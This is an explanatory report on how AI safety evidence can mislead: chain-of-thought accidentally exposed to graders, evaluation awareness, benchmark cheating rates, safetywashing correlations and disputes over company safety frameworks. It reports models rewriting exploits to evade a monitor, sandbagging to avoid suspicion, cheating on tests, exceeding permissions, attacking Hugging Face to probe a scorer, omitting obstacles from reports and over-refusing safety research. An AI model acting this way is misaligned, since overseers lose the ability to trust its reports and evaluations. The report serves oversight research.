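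The report also discloses that a technical error let the code that calculates rewards read the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a training task). The error occurred in tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

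Baker and colleagues deliberately penalised suspicious reasoning, and their model learned to hide its cheating. Anthropic's graders saw the reasoning by accident, so the pressure was probably much weaker. Anthropic says it is uncertain about the effect but finds it plausible that the error made the model somewhat better at keeping secrets or reasoning without writing its reasoning down.

Tests of those abilities gave mixed results. In SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier Claude models almost never managed this while writing long chains of thought, but Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. On a similar internal test, it scored slightly above or below an earlier Claude Opus model, depending on the setting. It was worse than Opus 4.6 at protecting a password through a long conversation. None of these comparisons isolates the effect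 of the error, because Mythos Preview is more capable than its predecessors in general, and Opus 4.6, the obvious comparison, was trained with the same error.

The AI safety group Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It points out that a separate, much smaller error had already exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic found and reported that error but missed the larger one.

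Redwood estimates that somebody who read 100 random inputs to the reward code, and knew what to look for, would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none of them is about 1 in 4,000. A sample of that size would have had at most a 1% chance of including the smaller error. For rare faults, Redwood suggests an automatic check that changes only the reasoning in an episode and tests whether the reward changes. It thinks one person could have set up a fairly reliable process in a couple of weeks.

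Redwood thinks Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and it doubts that these accidents are the main reason. It suspects that Claude does not clearly separate its private reasoning from its answers, so training that improves the answers also tidies the reasoning. If that is right, an approval standard based only on whether the reward code ever read the reasoning would miss the larger problem. Redwood also notes that Anthropic's case for the model's safety did not depend much on readable reasoning.

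### OpenAI finds the same mistake

In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training, since those models seemed quite willing to describe their plans to misbehave. OpenAI then built a system to detect when graders had read a model's reasoning during training, ran it on past training runs, and found that this had also happened with several recent models. Redwood, an informed outsider judging by the models' behaviour, had not noticed the problem.

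OpenAI concluded that accidentally letting graders see models' reasoning during training was unlikely to have substantially affected how well people could monitor those models. It showed a draft to Redwood Research, whose published assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, describes two main arguments from OpenAI. The first is that letting a grader see the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the scores it gave. The second is that OpenAI's monitorability score, which measures how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

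Redwood mostly agrees. It says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models, because a large effect on monitoring would have shown up, though a small and specific one might not have.

Redwood imagines a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected training attempts. The grader gives those attempts a worse score but is otherwise unaffected by the reasoning. The model learns to stop mentioning the wish, and its reasoning doesn't otherwise change, so its monitorability score stays the same. Redwood tentatively estimates a 3% chance that exposing reasoning to the grader suppressed mentions of power-seeking or something similarly worrying.

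The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so in this scenario about 1 attempt in 67,000 would have taught the model to keep quiet. (Redwood's text gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) If the training run involved ten trillion tokens (fragments of text), as Redwood guesses, 1 in 67,000 would still be about 150 million tokens.

Redwood also considers a grader whose score changes in 1% of cases because it saw the reasoning. OpenAI's comparison could not rule this out. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning may disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts are worded slightly differently, which is enough to hide a 1% effect.

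OpenAI answered part of this objection with experiments. In all but one, it put pressure on the reasoning in more training samples than the accident had affected in any released model, but various properties of the reasoning did not change. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But it thinks a habit of occasionally admitting to bad intentions could respond to training at a very different speed, and it would like OpenAI to test that directly.

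Even in Redwood's bad scenario, the model's reasoning would probably still expose it when it tried to do something harmful. But the developer would lose the earlier warning that the model had harmful aims. An overseer who has to decide before release needs that warning more than someone who monitors the model afterwards.

OpenAI's case is also more convincing to readers who trust the company. OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions by adding information to its post, but some claims still rest on evidence it did not share. Redwood says the post looks very reasonable to a reader who assumes the missing evidence is favourable, and "absolutely not convincing" to one who assumes OpenAI chose what to report in order to persuade. An approval standard has to work even for developers who select evidence in order to persuade, so an overseer should ask for more than OpenAI published.

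### Anthropic's argument that its tests stayed clean

Section 5.2.3 of Anthropic's April report examines whether training had made the tests the company used to judge Mythos Preview unreliable. Anthropic calls this kind of overfitting "Goodharting" and names two causes less obvious than training directly on a test. One is repeatedly adjusting the training until the test result improves. The other is grading a model's reasoning, which can distort the results even if the training tasks look nothing like the tests.

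Anthropic reports that it did not train against any monitor that reads the model's reasoning or activations, apart from the technical error and some early training examples that it had filtered with access to the reasoning. It excluded public test sets using canary strings, distinctive character sequences that test authors put in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them. It also did not build copies or near-copies of its alignment tests for training.

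Deciding what to do when a test finds a flaw is hard, since training the model until it passes may only hide the problem. Anthropic's response depends on the flaw. If a model refuses too many harmless requests, the company adds examples of the right behaviour. If a model has learned to exploit a badly designed training task, the company repairs the task. For subtler problems, it says, it looks for the cause and acts only when confident it has found the cause.

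When a model too often refused to help with AI safety research, Anthropic traced the refusals to an imbalance between existing datasets, which had made the model wary of prompts written in a certain style. It corrected the imbalance without training on any requests for safety research, so if the refusals then become rarer, the model can't simply have memorised the right answers to such requests. Anthropic took several months to deal with models that resorted to blackmail when acting as agents, and used training data very unlike the test that had revealed the problem. It has left some behaviour alone, such as whistleblowing by models, because it had not yet done enough work on the causes.

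Anthropic compares this system to the usual split of machine learning data into training, validation and test sets. Its audits and monitors serve as the test set, and staff do not tune fixes against them. When an audit reveals a problem, staff write a small fixed test that reproduces it and tune the fix against that test. The training data come from a third source.

Anthropic applied this to Mythos Preview after early versions, in internal use, gave themselves extra access, took destructive shortcuts and did more than users had asked for. It added training tasks that provoked such behaviour and penalised it. Staff designed these tasks to differ from the evaluations and did not check them against the evaluations along the way. Anthropic rewarded the model only for avoiding the bad behaviour, not for finishing the job, so the model had no incentive to finish by misbehaving more discreetly.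 Cundy and Gleave's models did have an incentive to deceive, because they received a higher reward for a lie that the detector missed than for the truth.

Anthropic concludes there is little risk that overfitting spoiled its alignment tests. Its precautions are sensible and address most of the ways training could have spoiled the results. But an audit stays fully held out only until somebody acts on its findings. If Anthropic fixes a problem that an audit revealed and then uses the same kind of audit to judge the new version, the audit has influenced the model a little, and that influence builds up over many versions. Anthropic acknowledges that its findings indirectly inform training. In the public text of the section, it does not say whether audit results helped decide which version of the model to release, so it is unclear whether the audits met the second condition for a held-out test.

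An outside overseer also has to take most of these statements on trust, and the company can be wrong about its own training. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it knew about the small error that had exposed some of the model's reasoning but not about the large one.

Another test in the report shows why it matters that Anthropic does not train models against its monitors. The company ran its training monitor on a set of known exploits, in which a model earns reward without doing the task properly. The monitor flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe problem. Staff then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of exploits that the monitor caught reliably, to make them harder to spot. After a single rewrite, all of them still counted as severe. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% dropped below that level. Anthropic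 considers the second condition unrealistically hard because it does not train against this monitor, but if it ever did so by accident, the 90% figure would no longer be reliable.

### How much a good alignment assessment shows

A model can recognise that it is being tested even if the test was kept out of its training. OpenAI says this evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

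To check whether Mythos Preview behaves better when it recognises a test, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with that recognition. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, which suggests that ordinary tests had made it look slightly safer in some respects than it was. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real. It also did not use the method in its most realistic audits, in which the model could use real tools on copies of the company's own code.

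Anthropic's main protection against evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, is evidence from monitored use inside the company. It describes this evidence as inherently immune to the problem. Employees give the model real work, so there is no test to recognise. But a model could still behave better because it notices the monitoring, and Anthropic says everyday work seldom includes the extreme situations that audits simulate.

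The evaluation suite missed the most worrying behaviour of the early versions, which appeared during complicated internal work. Anthropic says it was not aware of the level of risk when it first decided to deploy the model internally. That decision was also an approval, based on evidence that failed to show a serious fault. Monitoring during training had shown some loosely similar behaviour, but nobody knew what it would mean in real use.

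A favorable assessment should reassure an overseer only if few misaligned models would do equally well. Anthropic thinks a misaligned Mythos Preview would have done worse, mainly because the model is bad at hiding information. To pursue hidden aims consistently, it would have to keep them out of its reasoning throughout a long investigation, and the tests suggest it could rarely do so. This argument is reasonable for Mythos Preview but gets weaker as models improve. If a later model could hide its side task in a third of its attempts, an equally good audit result would be much weaker evidence of alignment.

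The secrecy tests might be misleading if the model did badly on purpose. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely but cannot rule it out. It found one transcript, from a test of AI research skills, in which Mythos Preview had several suspiciously good results to choose from and submitted a worse one to avoid suspicion.

Anthropic also says that its audits are weaker evidence about misbehaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, and the audit in its latest planted-flaw test did miss a flaw of that kind. Its conclusion about Mythos Preview is still fairly convincing because it also rests on internal use, the model's limited ability to hide things and experience with earlier models. But the company gives that experience less weight than it used to, because Mythos Preview was a bigger increase in capability than previous releases.

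### A score that depended on how to count cheating

METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and could not get a reliable result because the model cheated too much. Its tests estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

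METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
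| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The largest estimate is about 24 times as long. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

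METR follows the usual rule of counting a task as failed if the model cheats on it. This is fair when people want to know which model is best, since a model should get no credit for work it did not do. The rule is less suitable for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards, because a model that cheats on a task it could have completed honestly appears less capable than it is. Bergemann and colleagues assume that capability tests give a lower bound on what a system can do, but when a model cheats, that bound may be far too low.

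METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had given it. The outside measurement therefore contributed little to METR's conclusion, which relied partly on evidence from the developer instead.

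GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were quite overt, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents that the company then shared. METR found this reassuring and inferred that OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. It credited OpenAI with monitoring its internal use extensively and not training against the model's reasoning, though OpenAI had accidentally done so with GPT-5.4.

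METR says it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It had reason to worry because OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR saw the model reasoning about the test environment.

An overseer can still treat a lower rate of cheating as good evidence if the developer shows that it repaired the training tasks that had rewarded cheating, and that its monitors still catch cheating when it occurs. METR says that no ordinary test before release can establish this, because it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

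In July, AI agents OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR sent investigators to OpenAI for six days and published its findings in August. According to the summary in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents attacked because they wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. An agent rewarded for a high score has a reason to learn about the scorer whether or not it has the skill the evaluation measures. If it learns how the scorer works, its score becomes a less reliable measure of that skill, and in this case the attempt also harmed another company.

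### A shelved release and a model that rarely cheats

Internal tests have also stopped a release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in the company's own safety tests. OpenAI could have played down this evidence, so such standards can set a developer back. But one rejection is not enough to show how many unsafe models would have passed, and it gave OpenAI a strong reason to improve the next version's results on the same tests.

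The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and had a cheating rate of 0.8% in independent tests published on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, and Gray Swan (2026) says in its 1 December announcement that it pays for the public tests itself. Both facts make it less likely that Astra was simply trained to do well on the evaluation.

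The low rate may not be much of a change. The announcement lists GPT-6 Astra, released in September, among five models with rates between 0.7% and 9.5%, so GPT-6.2 Astra might cheat far less on this test than GPT-6 Astra did, or about as often. The 0.8% is also an average over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would get the same figure.

OpenAI's own tests do not suggest a general improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the system card (OpenAI's report on its safety tests of the new model), quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. The newer model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work, showed more signs of evaluation awareness, and in some tests was better at evading chain-of-thought monitors.

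thezvi adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without mentioning it in its reasoning. He argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so unchanged scores mean that developers are losing ground. He also expects that monitoring the chain of thought will soon be of little value where it matters, if it isn't already. That prediction goes well beyond a result from "some tests", and he accepts that a monitor that sees both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

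A second test of cheating gives much higher rates. CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, gives models hard tasks with a ready-made answer in a nearby file. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* reports that OpenAI's Astra, apparently the September version, cheated in 48.2% of trials. That is at least five times its rate on Gray Swan's test, if both tests used the same model. Rates also varied greatly by task. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of the games but every time it had to write complex reports or answer knowledge questions.

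The difference between the two tests may come partly from what counts as cheating. CheatBench did not expressly forbid the models to use the file, so some might have treated it as legitimate help. But after seven failed attempts to design a protein, one Claude Opus model found another agent's finished calculations, wrote that it should not look at or copy them, and then opened the file.

Instructions can change the results too. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* quotes Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, who says that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes keep cheating under control. METR likewise believes that the wording of prompts affects how often models cheat. A developer could therefore lower the measured cheating rate by adding a sentence to the model's instructions. Users would benefit if the sentence were also there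 in ordinary use, but testing with it would provide little evidence of how the model behaves without it.

The published results do not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less in real work or only on tests like Gray Swan's. Its low score and increased signs of evaluation awareness are close to the combination METR warned about in June. It would be useful to compare how often OpenAI's monitors caught GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra cheating on similar internal work. OpenAI would also need to measure how much of each model's cheating those monitors miss, because the newer model is better at evading some of them.

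## Studies of safety benchmarks and published safety claims

CheatBench and Gray Swan's test gave very different cheating rates for what appears to be the same OpenAI model. Researchers have looked for similar disagreements across dozens of models and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). Others have compared what AI companies publish with what they promised. Most of this work uses public material, so outsiders can check it, but such material rarely shows what a developer left out.

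### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined in *Safetywashing* whether models get better safety scores simply by being more capable. They converted each model's results on twelve ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge, to a common scale. They then combined these results into a single capability score, using the weighted sum that varied most between models (the first principal component). For the 26 chat models in the study, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in results on the twelve benchmarks.

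They then ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
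| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Social bias | 0.77 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
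| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low and conclude that around half of safety benchmarks correlate closely with capability.

The way a benchmark is scored can produce the link. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of it is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that is always equally confident, it comes to

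(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A model that is right 60% of the time and claims 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but claims 99% confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a better score, 0.05, because the second term of the Brier score improves with accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure that keeps only the first term, calibration error.

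A high correlation means that a developer could train a larger model, do no extra safety work and still report progress on "truthfulness". An overseer who required a high TruthfulQA score would mostly be approving the more capable models, which in this study also had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The score may still be right, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect whether the improvement came from safety work or size. But an overseer can't tell from the correlation whether an unsafe model of the same capability would have scored as well, and needs to know that. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to work on problems that making models larger won't solve.

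A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, either, since scores assigned by coin flips would also have a correlation near zero. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared benchmarks that passed Ren and colleagues' check. Apart from three jailbreak tests, most were barely correlated with one another, so they don't seem to measure one general quality of safety.

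Another reason for caution about the 2024 figures is that the models ranged from half a billion parameters to more than 70 billion, and capability differs so much over that range that it can dominate any ranking. The link might be much weaker among frontier models of similar strength. Companies with the largest computing budgets may also do the most safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability itself made no difference. Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory, which reasons from hypothetical risks to research problems, is a counterproductive guide for research, but correlations between test scores can't establish a claim that broad.

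### What later studies found

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often ranked models quite differently. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, however, the more capable models did worse. Scoring format was a better predictor than subject of whether two benchmarks would agree. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

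Scores on BBQ, a bias benchmark, can mislead people because they may partly reflect how well a model reasons. BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. They caution that weak agreement between safety benchmarks may reflect how varied safety is, and doesn't prove that the benchmarks were built badly.

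*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can recognise when an agent's recorded actions are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 on R-Judge's main measure, F1, which is higher than five of the 21 real models. F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record. If a share p of the records is unsafe, always answering "unsafe" scores 2p ÷ (1 + p), and in R-Judge p is 52.7%.

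Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored as the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The score doesn't distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so the model may have scored well partly because it couldn't do the tasks. On R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18.

Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample can mislead. In their first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model recognised correlated at 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation fell to 0.16 with 20 models. Their conclusions rest on about 20 models and one run of each benchmark, so some of the figures behind them could also change with more models or runs.

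Some newer tests seem to separate safety from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Ren and colleagues had counted that leaderboard as an alignment benchmark and found that its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with capability.

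### Publishing the best of many private versions

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The operator turns the votes into ratings adjusted for each opponent's strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test many unreleased versions there and publish only the best score. The study concerns rankings of capability and popularity, and doesn't allege that anyone did this with safety results.

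Meta tested 27 private model versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* says that the developer that tested 27 versions then made one public, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

The highest of several ratings is partly luck, an example of regressional Goodhart. To measure this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the operator. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a typical random error of about 11. With errors that large, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

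Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their paper gives it as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena, the site's operator, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores unrelated to its data. Arena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and said that this gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It said that any developer may test many versions, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

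The reply deals well with luck, since new votes on the released model average it out. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that the operator had skipped the more interesting point that developers can try dozens of versions and quietly drop all but one. New votes don't undo that choice, because a version that suits the site's voters unusually well will keep its high rating even if it is no better at anything else.

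Singh and colleagues found some evidence that a model can improve in this narrow way. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena's operator objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to Arena itself.

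Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once. By September 2025, the operator of the site, then called LMArena, had not fully adopted these proposals. It still allowed all developers to test several versions, but its policy was to mark a score as preliminary until the released model had received enough new votes.

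The same thing can happen with a safety test, because safety scores also depend partly on luck and developers also choose between versions. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, each of which complies with 2% of dangerous requests, and tests each on 500 requests. On average, the best-scoring version would comply with about 0.9% of the requests in its test, less than half the true rate. Keeping the questions private wouldn't prevent this, since the developer only needs to see the scores. Chatbot Arena keeps collecting votes after release, which can correct a lucky score, but a lucky safety score goes uncorrected unless someone repeats the test on the released model.

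### What companies promised and what they did

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice in use among its peers would score 54%. The scores measure how much companies promise, so a company could raise its score by promising more without changing what it does.

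Few outsiders have checked whether companies keep their safety promises. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this partly to scarce public information and the lack of standard audits. A study of earlier voluntary commitments, cited in the November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), found that companies did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting their models' weights from theft.

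The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared four companies' conduct with their own frameworks, and Gallagher presents the results in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

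A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but also says it is just below the threshold, which makes sense only for a rate of lying.) On a 1,000-question test, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, so 49% would be hard to tell from 51%. The published figure could mean that xAI made the model more honest, got lucky or picked a version that passed.

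Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026, it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later said that additional evaluations had confirmed it was safe. A week after the release, Google published Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible, though the timing and the score don't prove it.

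OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project is about the wording of OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, from February 2026, says that the company was treating a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time and activating the associated safeguards. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment. If it did, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, a Californian law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

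OpenAI denied this. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards apply only if a model can also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on substitute tests. It explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

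The question returned in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The framework says OpenAI will "halt further development" of a model with "Critical" cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…* (2026), Calvin and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project say that the models seemed to have reached that level. Johnston concedes that the phrase "of all severity levels", used of unknown security flaws, leaves room for dispute. The models had reportedly worked alone for days, so OpenAI could hardly reuse its February argument about independence. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about the threshold and promised a technical report instead. It first applied the "Critical" label in September, to Astra.

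Gallagher says that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner framework to comply with it, which kept the company's detailed commitments outside the law's scope. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but his account is unusually direct evidence that an approval standard puts pressure on the people who judge the results, even at a company that wrote the standard.

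### Weak tests and deliberate misrepresentation

Public documents can establish that a test is weak. Anyone can run a program that always answers "unsafe" on R-Judge, or check whether a benchmark's scores correlate with models' general capability. Documents can also show that a company released a model that missed the company's own threshold, as xAI did. They seldom show whether the people responsible knew that their evidence was poor or meant to mislead anyone.

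Most of what Ren and colleagues call safetywashing does not require an intent to mislead. They describe researchers who label work as safety research because a safety team did it, and applicants who stress safety because a funder wants it. They also mention companies that report safety scores to look good, which comes closer to deliberate misrepresentation. Google DeepMind has reported performance on BBQ's clear questions as a safety result, although BBQ includes those questions only for comparison. Ren and colleagues describe this as a mistake and cite nothing to suggest it was deliberate.

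Investigators would usually need internal records to establish intent, such as a list of discarded test results or messages in which staff discuss a test's faults. Volkswagen's software was such a record. OpenAI clarified its rule in the same document that applied it, and that timing is suggestive, but a company that had always read the rule that way might have done the same.

Intent matters for deciding on penalties and whether to trust a developer's next report, but intent doesn't change the value of the result the overseer already has.

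### Whether to regulate before the evidence is strong

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the evidence on AI risk is biased before it reaches policymakers, because companies disclose selectively and researchers study what is easy to measure. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, and researchers notice openly prejudiced answers more readily than subtle associations. A good record is also weak evidence that an unprecedented accident won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986.

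They also point to who pays for research. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities, where 88% of AI faculty had at some time worked for large technology companies or taken their money. That leaves few researchers with no connection to the industry, though it doesn't show that the money changed anyone's findings.

Casper and colleagues conclude that a high standard of proof for new rules favours industry. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. Companies may also avoid creating evidence, because lawyers warn them that written notes about a danger can help the other side in court. Hiscott accepts that the comparison with tobacco has limits, since some leaders of AI companies talk openly about the risks.

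The opposing camp includes 17 researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani, who argue that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The web version of *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also quotes Martin Casado, a technology investor who wants to keep existing rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. The reasoning is that a strict rule imposes costs immediately and may target the wrong thing.

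The benchmark studies give this camp some support. A law requiring a high TruthfulQA score for release would largely have rewarded capability, and it would have given companies a reason to keep improving that score. Casper and colleagues object that five of the article's 17 authors had company affiliations it didn't list. The omission is a good reason to demand disclosure, but it doesn't rebut the article's argument.

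The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce information. Their fifteen proposals include registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues also favour registration and incident reporting, but do not say what regulators should do about them.

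Compulsory risk assessments can turn into paperwork, as the Nimrod safety case did, so Casper and colleagues are too optimistic about them when they call the downside of a registration rule practically negligible. They rely on courts and the public to scrutinise the documents. That could work where outsiders can check the claims, but it would work less well if the only other reader were an auditor the developer chose.

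An approval standard backed by the power to refuse release is a substantive rule, so the argument for process rules doesn't justify it directly. Such a standard also shifts the burden of proof from critics, who would otherwise have to prove that a model is dangerous, to the developer, who must prove that it is safe. Weak evidence therefore stops favouring developers and, if the standard is strict, keeps the model off the market.

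## Test designs meant to be hard to pass without being safe

When the developer has to show that its system is safe, the overseer needs tests that an unsafe system rarely passes, even after the developer has worked on passing them. Researchers have proposed several designs that each block some of the ways an unsafe system could pass, but all of them have known ways of failing.

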